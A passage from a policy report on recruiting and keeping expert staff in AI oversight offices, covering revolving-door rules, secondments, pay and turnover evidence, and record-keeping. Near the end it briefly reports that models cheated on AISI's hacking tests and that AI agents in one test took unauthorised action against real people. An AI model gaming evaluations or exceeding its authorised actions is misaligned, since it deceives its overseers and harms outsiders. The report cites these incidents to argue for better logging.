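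For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. In October 2025 the government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised on the most senior cases but could not enforce its advice. The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of senior officials and special advisers, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those of ministers. Departments still handle most other staff, so AISI's parent department decides most cases involving AISI evaluators. That department also wants AISI to attract people from industry, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

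Former EU officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or set conditions if it is related to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests. Senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues for a year after leaving. The rules extend in principle to contract agents. This could be awkward for the AI Office, whose specialists may have to leave after six years and then need the Commission's approval to work in the industry they know best.

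### Do cooling-off periods deter recruits?

A waiting period makes sense if a former official's influence fades over time. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes research on companies that received SEC letters questioning their financial filings. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of having to amend the filing, and the difference came from lawyers who had left the SEC recently and still knew people there.

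Restricting the work officials can do after they leave government may make fewer people want the job. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared American states that restricted lobbying by former legislators with states that had not yet done so or never did. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. About 15% fewer new candidates stood for office, and the share of sitting legislators who sought re-election rose by 3.7 points, from 78%.

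An AI office might welcome the slower exits but not the smaller supply of recruits. The laws also deterred moderates more than candidates with strong views. This matches Gailmard and Patty's model, in which the people who stay in government without much material reward are those who care most about policy. The effects may differ in size for evaluators, who don't have to win elections as legislators do. Still, a long ban could leave an AI office with a narrower range of opinion.

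The best evidence on federal officials comes from *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which analysed nearly 22 million payroll records from 2004 to 2021. If officials value the chance to move to industry, some should keep their pay just below the level that triggers the one-year ban. The paper found a clear cluster just below that level in 35 agencies. An estimated 31% of staff in those agencies held their pay down because of the ban, giving up about $11,000 a year on average. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff clustered below the threshold only after that. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found similar behaviour among congressional staff, who have their own pay threshold.

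This is strong evidence that officials think about industry jobs long before they leave, but weaker evidence that they go easy on companies as a result. Agencies with these clusters had 51% fewer paperwork regulations in force, but they also differed from other agencies in their powers and independence, and the study could not rule out every other explanation.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate what other policies would do.

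| Simulated policy | Change in leniency | Change in the number of people joining government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | +1.3% | +0.11% |
| Extend the ban to two years | −0.11% | Slight fall |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.3% | −3.0% |

The ban makes little difference in the model partly because staff can avoid it by staying below the threshold, but they can't avoid monitoring. The recruitment figures come from simulations and depend on an assumed response to pay. Still, they suggest that an AI office would gain more from having a colleague check every important report than from a longer ban.

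The American rule's tiny effect on recruitment probably wouldn't carry over to a ban on taking any job at an AI company. The American rule lets former officials start a new job immediately, and most of them have many possible employers outside the industry they regulated. An evaluator who earns $195,000 and could earn $1 million at an AI company would lose about $800,000, or roughly four years' government salary, by waiting a year. Many would not join the institute on those terms.

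A narrower rule would restrict recruits much less. It could let evaluators join a company's research team at once but bar them for a year from contacting their old office on its behalf, and for longer from working on any evaluation they had helped to run. The government could require the few who know the most sensitive unpublished tests to wait six months on full pay before joining a company. At AISI's top ordinary salary of £145,000, that would cost up to £72,500 a person. If ten such people left for companies each year, it would cost at most £725,000, about 1% of the institute's budget. The wait would give the institute six months to replace the test questions they knew.

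## Can secondments and short government tours supply expertise?

A long ban on company jobs would put many specialists off government work. A government can instead borrow them from their employers for a fixed time. AISI's fixed-period appointments and the EU AI Office's six-year contracts also limit how long people stay, but a secondee has an employer to go back to, which may still be paying them.

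### Who pays, and what the borrowed person may see

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at American universities, has used it heavily. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) describes how these loans work:

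1. NSF and the scientist's home institution sign an agreement on salary, benefits and how they will share the cost.
2. The institution keeps paying the scientist, and NSF refunds most of the money. From 2017, new agreements generally required the institution to bear at least 10%.
3. The scientist does the same work as a permanent NSF employee in a similar post.
4. The posting lasts up to two years at first. If all three parties agree, they can extend it to a maximum of four.

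Scientists on loan to the National Science Foundation are not federal employees, so federal pay limits don't apply to them. In 2017, 63 of the 162 scientists on loan earned more than $187,000, the top rate for senior career officials, and 36 of those 63 worked in computing or engineering.

The method works less well for staff from AI companies. On NSF's terms, the government would pay $900,000 a year to borrow an engineer who earns $1 million. The company could offer to cover the whole salary, but it would then be paying one of its own overseers.

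Engineers on loan from AI companies are also limited in which models they can test. Suppose a company lends an engineer to an office that tests four companies' models, including its own. The engineer can't fairly judge the home company's model, and the other three companies won't want a rival's employee to see their unreleased models. The engineer could still write testing software, train colleagues or evaluate models that anyone can download.

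### Short terms at DARPA

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the usual example of short tours that work. It pays companies and universities to develop military technology, and about 100 programme managers propose and run the projects. Managers usually stay three to five years, starting with a two-year contract, according to Ranka's *DARPA*, a former programme manager's account. The agency replaces about a fifth of them each year. Their identity badges show the date they are due to leave, according to DARPA (2016), an official description of the agency.

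DARPA's staff think the limit makes people hurry and more willing to take risks. New managers also find it easier to stop a failing project, because they didn't start it. The agency even sees an advantage in forgetting, which is March's argument for turnover in a changing world. Long-serving employees may treat an old failure as proof that something is impossible, even after new tools have made it feasible. For example, armed forces had long wanted aircraft that radar could barely detect, but the most effective shapes were too unstable to fly until computers could make thousands of small corrections.

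The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from DARPA's own managers, and no similar agency with permanent managers exists for comparison. Ranka also says only five or ten programmes in 100 typically meet their goals and reach users. DARPA can accept that rate because one success may be worth more than all the failures cost.

Short terms also depend on fast hiring. Ranka started work three weeks after meeting the director. By the earlier staffing formula, an agency with 100 posts and 20% turnover would have about one empty post if hiring took three weeks, and 17 if it took a year.

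DARPA is less forgetful than its turnover suggests, because other people stay or come back:

- Its contracting office recruits experienced officials. The office's deputy director said, "This is not a training ground."
- Support contractors often work across several programmes and offices, according to DARPA's *Government contractors*, so they can outlast a particular manager's project.
- Directors have typically been programme managers themselves.
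- Former staff meet current staff at occasional events to pass on lessons and contacts. An archived DARPA page calls them "the living repository of agency history".

New managers also inherit a standard set of questions that every proposed programme must answer, including how people solve the problem today, what is new about the approach and how anyone will know whether it worked. This keeps a way of thinking in use even if nobody remembers the programmes that shaped it.

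Some knowledge is still lost when programme managers leave. DARPA's *Our Research*, an archive of finished programmes, warns that the people who ran them may no longer be available to answer questions. GAO found that DARPA left its programme managers to get new technology into use but gave them limited training for it. One manager thought this work could take five or ten years, longer than most managers stay.

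Unlike DARPA, an AI oversight office deals with the same companies after each project ends, and its officials need to remember how those companies behaved. DARPA's approach therefore suits a team that invents new tests better than one that deals with companies. An office that relied on contractors for its memory would also have to check whether those contractors worked for AI companies.

### What NSF's reviewers found

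NSF borrows scientists from outside the agency for temporary posts and calls them "rotators". They help decide which research to fund, and many have led divisions.

The arrangement costs more than permanent staff would. *Statement of Allison C. Lerner* (2015), testimony to Congress by NSF's inspector general, put the extra cost of 184 rotators at $6.7 million a year, or about $36,000 each. Temporary living expenses came to $3.8 million, more than the $3 million or so in extra salary, because nearly all the rotators came from outside the Washington area. For an AI office, a specialist it couldn't otherwise get might be worth the extra $36,000.

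Conflicts of interest are a more serious objection. Lerner described a rotator who joined NSF in March 2012. Her supervisor at her home institution had worried about how the move would affect the institution's funding, but nobody made a plan to manage the conflict. The rotator took her required ethics training on the last day of the year, after several reminders. Meanwhile, she reviewed proposals that included letters of support from her home institution, one of which she had written herself.

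NSF's ethics official asked for a new review of the awards she had approved. Her supervisor assured his managers that there was no problem before he had heard from the independent reviewer, who saw little justification for the award in question. A second reviewer found no favouritism, but nobody had told her about the conflicts of interest. When investigators told her about them, she said NSF should not have made the award.

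After the rotator left, her institution applied for $14 million for a project she would lead. She was not supposed to discuss proposals directly with NSF staff for a year. The computer system should have displayed a warning but didn't, because the application used a new identity number for her that wasn't linked to her time at NSF. Lerner could not establish who had created the number, but it appeared to be someone inside the agency.

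This was one rotator in one division, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts were. NSF later told its inspector general's office that the risk of rotators opening their own proposals was too low to justify changes, according to the office's audit, *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017).

The same investigation found a failure of institutional memory. The official record for one award named a decision-maker who had not independently considered it, and omitted the people who had made the decision and written the justification. Some rotators in that part of NSF also believed they could require their successors to honour unwritten funding promises. Similarly, a borrowed evaluator in an AI office might tell a company that a partial answer was good enough, and if the evaluator left without recording the conversation, the office would have only the company's account of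 it.

NSF protected against lost knowledge mainly by pairing rotators with permanent deputies. Two executives told GAO they liked this arrangement, and another employee recalled that a rotator without such a deputy had caused inefficiencies throughout the first year. GAO interviewed only a handful of people, but the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) includes staffing figures that show how widespread the pairing was.

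| Post in October 2024 | Rotators | Permanent and other federal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant director (leads a directorate) | 6 | 2 |
| Deputy assistant director | 0 | 7 |
| Division director | 18 | 18 |
| Deputy division director | 1 | 27 |

Pairing rotators with permanent deputies has a drawback for the deputies. One permanent employee told GAO that rotators' posts always went to other rotators, leaving her no prospect of promotion. Other staff had been promoted, and 32 of 88 executives in the scientific directorates had previously held staff-level posts. But the deputies, whom the agency needs to keep, have less reason to stay if they expect never to lead.

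NSF also had a legal problem, because government guidance since 2022 has barred people who aren't federal employees from supervising those who are. Zhang (2026) reported in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* that the agency had moved rotators out of supervisory posts and planned to cut their number from nearly 400 to about 70. All seven new directorate heads had been deputies. NSF could make that change quickly because it had kept experienced people in those posts.

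NSF lost rotators during a much larger upheaval. In February 2026 it had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). It will therefore be hard to tell whether losing rotators made NSF's decisions better or worse.

In 2018 GAO found that NSF had never fully evaluated what rotators contributed, partly because they worked alongside permanent staff on the same tasks. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) concluded that rotators helped diversify the agency's workforce and deepen its connections with institutions around the country. Those are real benefits, but they don't show whether rotators chose better research.

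### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the US government launched Tech Force to recruit early-career technologists for two-year terms. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the programme, wanted 1,000 people in the first group. About 500 were at work by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), up from ten in May and about 60 in June.

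That is half the target but large compared with earlier programmes. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year and the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group.

Central recruitment did not remove the delays inside agencies. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said it still took a long time to get a chosen candidate into the job. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and his employer then temporarily put him on leave.

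OPM's figures are headcounts and don't measure what those people have achieved. Nobody has yet completed a two-year term, so it is too early to know what will remain after they leave. Tech Force's main purpose is to modernise the government's own technology, so counting its 500 members as 500 more people overseeing AI companies would be a mistake.

About 440 of the 500 Tech Force staff arrived in the roughly five months since June. If they all serve exactly two years, they will leave within five months of each other, around the 2028 presidential election. Agencies could then lose many of them just as political leaders and senior career officials also start to leave.

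A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, Newhouse reported in November (*Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, 2026). Keeping 100 of the current fellows might preserve more institutional memory than recruiting another 500 for two years.

Companies also have a large role in Tech Force. It had 37 partners by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. According to OPM, the partners provide training, nominate employees for temporary government service and help create paths to private-sector jobs for people who finish their terms. They include the AI companies Scale AI and Cognition AI. An employee on loan from either could help replace an old benefits system without much risk, but should not help decide how the government tests AI models.

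### Staff lent by ministries and EU governments

Borrowing staff from another public body avoids most commercial conflicts of interest. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology, relies partly on staff lent by ministries and other bodies. When these officials return, they can explain the institute's tests to the ministries that write policy.

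But an official on loan usually depends on the home ministry for the next promotion. If that ministry also promotes the AI industry, a finding that embarrasses a Japanese company could be awkward for the official. The institute's memory also depends on when ministries recall and replace their officials. If a ministry recalls one official in March and sends another in April, the two may never work together.

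The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts" from EU governments on similar terms. The home government keeps paying the salary, and the Commission normally adds a living allowance. The experts may take instructions only from the Commission, and they generally return home within four years.

Secondments from national governments can bring specialists to the EU AI Office without its usual recruitment procedure. They can also create conflicts of interest. An official from the French economy ministry, for example, might have to assess Mistral, a Paris-based AI company that the ministry wants to succeed. The Commission can keep that official off the case, but a general sympathy for light regulation would be harder to remove. When the secondment ends, the expert's knowledge stays in public service, so a national regulator can use it and the AI Office can still call the expert about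 old decisions.

### Fellows paid by outside foundations

Charitable foundations pay some of the people who work on AI policy in US government offices, usually through a nonprofit that runs a fellowship, so the office gets a specialist at little or no cost. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from some nonprofits, and congressional offices have their own arrangements for fellows.

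In 2023 Politico reported on fellows placed in government by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded mainly by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Critics said the fellows were steering policymakers' attention towards catastrophic risks and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also pointed to the foundation's links with leading AI companies, which might benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Horizon replied that it didn't direct the fellows' work in government.

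The reply answers only part of the criticism. A funder can influence an office without giving orders, by choosing which subjects to pay for. If a foundation pays for three specialists in biological weapons and nobody pays for one in employment discrimination, the office will probably do more work on weapons. But a busy office without specialists would have to rely more on company lobbyists, who have their own interests.

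Publishing the name of each fellow's funder would help outsiders judge the risk, and drawing fellows from several programmes would reduce any one funder's influence. The office should also budget for a permanent post if it needs a fellow's skills every year. Otherwise, the fellow's funder can end the work by spending its money elsewhere.

### How to keep what a borrowed specialist learns

The safest plan is to pair every borrowed specialist with a permanent colleague. If that colleague also knows the reasons for a decision and has a 10% chance of leaving each year, there is an 81% chance that someone in the office will still know those reasons two years after the tour ends, and a 66% chance after four years.

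The next specialist should arrive before the last one leaves. If each tour lasts two years, paying both specialists for a two-month overlap costs about 8% of one tour's salary. A secondment agreement could also require the home employer, such as a university, to make the specialist available for questions during the following year. DARPA relies on the goodwill of its former staff for this.

A borrowed specialist is most useful with a clear task that ends before the tour does. For example, a university chemist could spend a year designing a test of whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds, then three months watching permanent staff run it. Whenever the staff have to ask the chemist what to do, they have found a gap in the instructions. A chemist who spent the same 15 months answering questions as they came up might do as much good work, but would leave much less of it behind.

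Tasks that depend on a continuing relationship, such as negotiating access to a company's models, should stay with permanent staff. If a secondee has to attend meetings for these tasks, a permanent colleague should attend too and write down anything either side promises.

A secondee's independence from the home employer depends partly on who controls their pay and promotion. The host office should set the secondee's work and judge its quality, and the employer should have no say over the findings. Even then, secondees may hesitate to criticise an employer they will return to. An engineer on loan from an AI company would go back to managers who had read the criticism, whereas a university chemist can criticise the company without harming an academic career.

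## What keeps expertise in an office when people leave?

Pairing a borrowed specialist with a permanent colleague only works if the colleague stays. An office can try to keep its people longer, and it can also arrange its work so that it loses less when they leave. Higher pay may delay a resignation and good records preserve some knowledge, but neither measure achieves both aims.

### Does higher pay reduce turnover?

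Inadequate pay was the main reason people left the SEC, according to GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2001), which surveyed current and former staff. GAO later told Congress that turnover among the agency's lawyers, accountants and examiners had been almost twice the government-wide average. In 2002 Congress freed the SEC from the general limits on federal pay so that it could match the pay at other financial regulators.

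GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) found staff clearly happier with their pay and flexible hours than in 2001. They were less happy with their supervisors, how promptly managers passed on information, and the system for appraising their work. The survey doesn't show whether fewer people left. It measured satisfaction and dropped the earlier questions about reasons for leaving. It also excluded anyone hired in the previous three years, so it missed the people attracted by higher pay.

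The US Interior Department's oil and gas regulators provide a better test, because GAO counted departures before and after a pay rise. The department had trouble keeping petroleum engineers, who review drilling plans, and inspectors, who visit the sites. In North Dakota, inspectors could earn 60% to 70% more in industry, and companies paid new engineers at least twice what the department paid mid-career engineers, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2014).

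From April 2012, Congress raised base pay by 25% for offshore petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf of Mexico, but not for inspectors or onshore engineers. *Oil And Gas Management* (Rusco, 2010) reported turnover by office for 2004 to 2008. The table compares the yearly averages from those figures with GAO's rates for the 2012 financial year.

| Staff | Pay rise in April 2012 | Average yearly turnover, 2004–08 | Turnover, 2012 |
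|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore petroleum engineers | 25% of base pay in the Gulf | 8% | Below 9.1% |
| Offshore inspectors | None | 10% | 10.1% |
| Onshore petroleum engineers | None | 23% | 21.7% |

In 2012 offshore engineers left far less often than onshore ones, but that was already true before the pay rise. None of the three rates changed much. This is weak evidence against higher pay because the rise covered only the last five months of the 2012 financial year, and the earlier offshore rate rests on three departures among about eight engineers. The rise was also worth less than 25% in practice because it didn't include the usual supplement for expensive areas. Staff at one Texas office got nothing extra because their supplement was already higher than the rise.

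Turnover comparisons depend heavily on the years chosen. Turnover among offshore inspectors climbed from 4.3% in 2005 to 19% in 2008, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Politics and the MMS*. A comparison of 2008 with 2012 would show turnover almost halving, although the inspectors got no special pay rate. Farquhar (2014), testifying for the department, called it "remarkable" that the offshore regulator now kept staff almost as well as employers nationally. For the inspectors, at least, retention was no better than its earlier average.

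GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) had much more data, covering about 29,000 federal employees hired into these occupations between 2003 and 2014. Each extra $1,000 of yearly pay was associated with about 2% lower odds of leaving. Retention payments and student loan help were also linked to fewer departures, perhaps partly because staff had to agree to stay for a set time in return. People were more likely to leave when energy companies' share prices were rising quickly.

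The department later used these tools much more widely, and by 2015 it could pay some staff 35% above base. GAO reports that the department's own review of 2016 to 2018 found a net gain in key staff and credited the special rates. That is plausible, but officials had said earlier that a slump in the oil industry was also helping them, and the review doesn't separate the two effects.

In the earlier example of a 100-post office with 25% turnover, GAO's estimate implies that a pay rise of $20,000 a person would cut turnover to about 18%. Cutting it to 12.5%, half the original rate, would take about $42,000. But the estimate comes from occupations where industry paid perhaps twice as much as government, and AI companies may pay five times as much or more. For an evaluator who could earn an extra $800,000, a $42,000 rise would close about a twentieth of the gap. It is more likely to keep someone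 who likes the job but can't afford to live near it than someone a company has decided to recruit.

Onshore petroleum engineers also left fastest where there was most to oversee. Between 2010 and 2012, their turnover averaged 21.2% a year at the five offices with the most drilling applications and 11.4% elsewhere. An AI office should expect the same in a boom, so it needs permission to raise retention payments quickly. Interior first requested special pay rates in February 2011, and the money arrived 14 months later.

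### What companies can't match

Meaningful work evidently isn't enough to keep everyone in an office. SEC staff told GAO in both surveys that they found their work meaningful, yet in the years before the reform they were leaving at almost twice the usual rate.

The content of the job also matters. Interior's natural resource specialists, many of them biologists, had no equivalent job in the oil industry, so higher industry pay wasn't a reason to leave. They were still more likely than inspectors to leave, and some went to other federal agencies where they could make more use of their training. An evaluator who joined an institute to study dangerous capabilities may likewise leave if they spend most of the week arranging meetings and clearing reports.

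AISI can offer its staff early access to models from several rival companies, which no single company can do. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). A tester at a company knows that company's models more deeply but sees a competitor's models only when they go on sale. AISI's access depends on the companies' consent, so working there would become less attractive if one of them withdrew.

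Letting staff choose their research and publish it also costs little and gives them a reason to stay. AISI staff published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants in the journal *Science*, which helps an academic career in a way that a confidential company report doesn't. Researchers at the American centre lost part of this benefit when the White House stopped the centre's public reports.

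Promotion is harder to arrange. Limited chances of advancement made it harder to keep people, according to almost 60% of the answers in GAO's survey of Interior offices. Many organisations promote specialists by making them managers. An AI office that does this with its best evaluator keeps the person but loses most of their testing work. A senior technical grade avoids the problem by offering specialists a manager's pay and standing without requiring them to manage anyone. It should carry authority, such as the final say on whether a test is sound, since in Gailmard and Patty's model officials become experts because they are given discretion.

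### Paying for oversight with industry money

A government can also put an oversight body outside the civil service's pay system and charge the industry for it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, is a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Its members' fees fund it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

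In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for AI. Companies would at first share their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea.

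The argument for the proposal is largely about expertise. Barbara Kellerman's *AI – Who Must Lead?* quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who describes it as the best chance of getting a well-funded, technically capable safety team without waiting years. The companies could afford such a team, since 100 specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, and a few individual researchers have pay packages worth more than that.

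The obvious objection is that the companies would be paying the people who judge them. FINRA can risk offending a member because it has thousands of them, but an AI body might have five. If those five contributed equally and voluntarily, a company angered by a finding could leave and take a fifth of the budget with it. A levy fixed in law would prevent this, because each company would owe the money whatever the body found. The government would also need to set the amount and choose the body's head, or the companies could weaken the body while still paying.

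Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block AI releases from the day it opens. That would make the overseer more independent of the companies. But the agency would struggle to recruit people who could tell which releases to block unless Congress exempted it from ordinary federal pay and hiring rules, as Congress did for pay at the SEC.

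Industry funding has not guaranteed stable or loyal staff elsewhere. The FDIC is funded by banks' insurance premiums but still struggled to fill its examiner posts in New York. The PCAOB, a private non-profit under the SEC much like FINRA, is funded by fees from companies and brokers, but some of its staff still leaked information to KPMG. Higher pay would narrow the pay gap with AI companies, but an industry-funded AI overseer would need the same safeguards against favours and leaks as a government office.

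### What set processes can preserve

Some specialists will leave an office however well it treats them. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) studied 48 months of turnover at the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores whose managers let staff deviate from the chain's standard procedures, but rising turnover did no harm where managers enforced those procedures.

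Managers who enforce procedures may also be better at training or scheduling, so the procedures may not explain the whole effect. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that repeats known tasks. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (Wynen and colleagues, 2019) found that, in 30 divisions of one public agency, performance on tasks with firm rules improved with turnover up to a point and then got worse. A good rulebook may therefore help an office cope with only a limited number of departures.

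Running a standard test on a new model is close to shop work in this sense. AISI runs these tests mainly with Inspect, a software library it made public in 2024. Inspect handles the parts that most evaluations share, such as sending prompts to a model, letting it use tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having another model grade the answers.

Because AISI gave the software away, some people outside the institute also know how to use it. Governments, companies and academics now use Inspect and related tools, according to Beaumont. A recruit may therefore arrive already knowing the system and need less training than a private tool would require. In June 2026 AISI also released an "Engineering Playbook" containing parts of the software behind its research.

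A fixed procedure can also preserve a mistake. Standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent may use on a task. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. A team that still used the old limit would have kept producing consistent scores that understated what newer models could do. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. An automated scoring system can count a cheat as a success until someone reads what the model did.

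Ton and Huckman's result therefore covers only part of an evaluator's job. An office should enforce its procedures for running tests and storing results, but it should also expect evaluators to question those procedures, and give them time to do so.

### Logs and reasons

Stored results are most valuable when they include everything the model did, not just its score. If an office discovers a new way that models cheat on tests, it can search its old logs for the same behavior and correct the scores. With only the scores, it would have to run the tests again, which may be impossible if companies have withdrawn the models. AISI's first report on trends in AI capabilities drew on two years of its tests, and it would have been much harder to produce if each team had kept its results in its own format.

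Logs are too long for anyone to read in full. AISI has released tools to help, including Transect, which lets an evaluator follow an agent's work, find the passages that need attention and check an interpretation against the original. Such a tool speeds up the search, but the evaluator still has to suspect a particular problem to go looking for it.

An office needs to record the reasons for its rules separately from the rules themselves. In the earlier example, an institute ran each of its chemistry tests ten times. A useful note on that rule would take a few lines to describe the incident that led to it, the cheaper options the team rejected and what would justify a change. It might add that if a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten. A successor short of money could then make an informed choice about whether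 to reduce the number of runs.

The note should be beside the setting in the test code, where anyone who changes the number will see it. If it is kept in a separate archive, people might not think to look for it, as Pollitt warned.

AISI has produced a good public example. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident, then a description of its security changes, and in October an investigation of why the model behaved as it did. An engineer who joins in 2028 and is frustrated by the new restrictions can read why AISI introduced them.

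Officials will be less frank about companies in writing. An evaluator may hesitate to write "I think they knew about this and didn't tell us" in a file that the company's lawyers might one day obtain. A rule that requires staff to record every doubt could lead them to record only the safe ones. The office can protect internal notes as far as the law allows, but staff will still share some doubts only in conversation.

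### Pairs and overlapping handovers

To retain those doubts, an office needs a second person who was there. Each evaluator can lead on one company and support on another, so pairing doesn't double the number of staff. The supporting evaluator should sit in on calls and read some of the raw logs before hearing the lead's opinion. When the two disagree, the lead then explains reasoning that would otherwise have gone unstated.

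Working alongside veterans trains newer staff, but only while the veterans are still there. An Interior official in Alaska told GAO that the main effect of the region's hiring problems was that senior geologists and engineers had fewer chances to train newcomers. The work was so specialised that recruits often had no related experience. An office that pairs its experts with newer staff only when the experts are about to leave has probably started too late.

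Overlapping handovers let a replacement ask the departing employee questions and meet their contacts. In *How Costly is Turnover?*, Kuhn and Yu studied small retail sales teams whose members had to give notice before leaving. Partly because of the employer's hiring policies, only 25% of departures left a team short of staff. The total cost of turnover was modest, and a 10% increase in turnover cost about as much as a 0.6% wage rise.

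AI evaluators are much harder to replace than salespeople. If an evaluator gives two months' notice and hiring takes six, the post will be empty for four months, with no handover. An office that loses about 22 people a year can predict that several will leave in the next six months, though not which ones, so it can start recruiting for the most common roles before anyone resigns.

A month's overlap between each of the 22 leavers and their replacement would cost 22 months of salary, a little under two person-years. The 100-post office has about 11 posts empty at any time, so the unspent salaries should cover it. The usual obstacle is a rule that two people can't occupy one post.

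| Method | What it preserves | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and other shared code | How to run and mark a test | Signs that the test no longer measures the right thing |
| Stored logs | Everything the model did | Which passages matter, and why |
| Decision records | Reasons and rejected options | Doubts that are too weak or too sensitive to write down |
| Paired posts | Some of those doubts, and how a colleague reaches a judgment | Anything the pair never worked on together |
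| Overlapping handovers | Contacts, and answers to the newcomer's questions | Answers to questions the newcomer doesn't yet know to ask |

### Memory held by other organisations

Regulators that need the same specialists can share them. Energy, health and financial regulators may each need an AI evaluator only a few times a year, which is too seldom to keep one busy or give that person much experience. A shared team would see more cases and could keep working if someone resigned. It would know less about hospitals or banks, so each regulator would still need someone who could explain its sector to the team and understand the team's findings.

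Without such arrangements, Interior's three oil and gas bureaus competed for the same applicants and ran separate stalls at recruitment events. The onshore bureau obtained a 35% special pay rate for its natural resource specialists, while managers at one offshore bureau didn't know they could ask for the same. In 2016 the onshore bureau had 59 training staff, one offshore bureau had six, and the other had nobody to design courses. GAO reports that the department didn't set up a joint working group on staffing until June 2019.

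The British and American national AI institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and exchange staff. Later that year they published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A similar British agreement with Canada provided for secondments, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The British institute has since agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

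Joint testing preserves more expertise than exchanging reports, because both teams observe the same model and argue about what its behaviour means. If an American evaluator leaves, someone in London still remembers the argument. Joint testing also helped keep results public. AISI published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the American centre's own public reports were on hold.

But a foreign institute is only a partial backup. It may be unable to share classified findings or what a company told it in confidence, and either government can end the partnership. Two institutes that use the same software and methods may also miss the same problems, so they should sometimes test a model separately before they compare results.

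Independent evaluators (private firms and non-profits that test AI models) also hold useful knowledge. AISI worked with the security company Irregular to show how computing budgets affect hacking scores, and with Gray Swan on an exercise that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Outside teams can specialise in one method for years, and a government can hire them within weeks for an urgent test.

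Relying on contractors to test AI models is risky. They may also work for the companies whose models they judge, and they lose staff to those companies just as governments do. When a contract ends, the contractor's knowledge leaves too. An office that has stopped doing its own tests can't easily judge the quality of a contractor's work.

The contract can reduce these risks by requiring the evaluator to hand over its report together with its test code and full logs, preferably in a format such as Inspect's. Officials should then rerun a sample of the tests themselves. If they repeat one test in ten, they keep their skills in use and have some chance of noticing when the evaluator's standards slip.

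### What the 100-post office could gain

The office in the original example lost a quarter of its staff each year, and its 100 posts produced what 78 experienced staff would.

Hiring could be faster. Interior says it cut its average hiring time from 190 days in 2009 to 80 in 2012, through steps such as standardizing job descriptions and involving fewer managers in approvals. The figures are doubtful, since some records gave hiring times of a day or less. Hiring petroleum engineers and inspectors also still took more than 120 days on average. But going from six months to three looks achievable for an office with flexible hiring rules like AISI's.

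Training could also be shorter if recruits arrive knowing the software and can read the reasons for past decisions. Suppose they then do three-quarters of the usual work in their first year instead of half. Suppose also that a $20,000 pay rise lowers turnover by as much as GAO's estimate implies, although AI specialists may respond less, and that pairing takes 5% of everyone's time, or about two hours a week.

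The last column shows the chance that, after three years, nobody who knew the reason for a decision still works in the office. The figures are based on the assumptions that only one person knew the reason unless the office pairs its staff, and that people leave independently of one another.

| Change to the office | Output, in experienced staff | Chance that nobody who knew is left |
|---|---|---|
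| None | 78 | 58% |
| Posts filled in three months | 82 | 58% |
| Shorter training | 83 | 58% |
| Pay rise, with turnover down to 18% | 83 | 45% |
| All three | 91 | 45% |
| Pairing alone | 74 | 33% |
| All three, with pairing | 87 | 20% |

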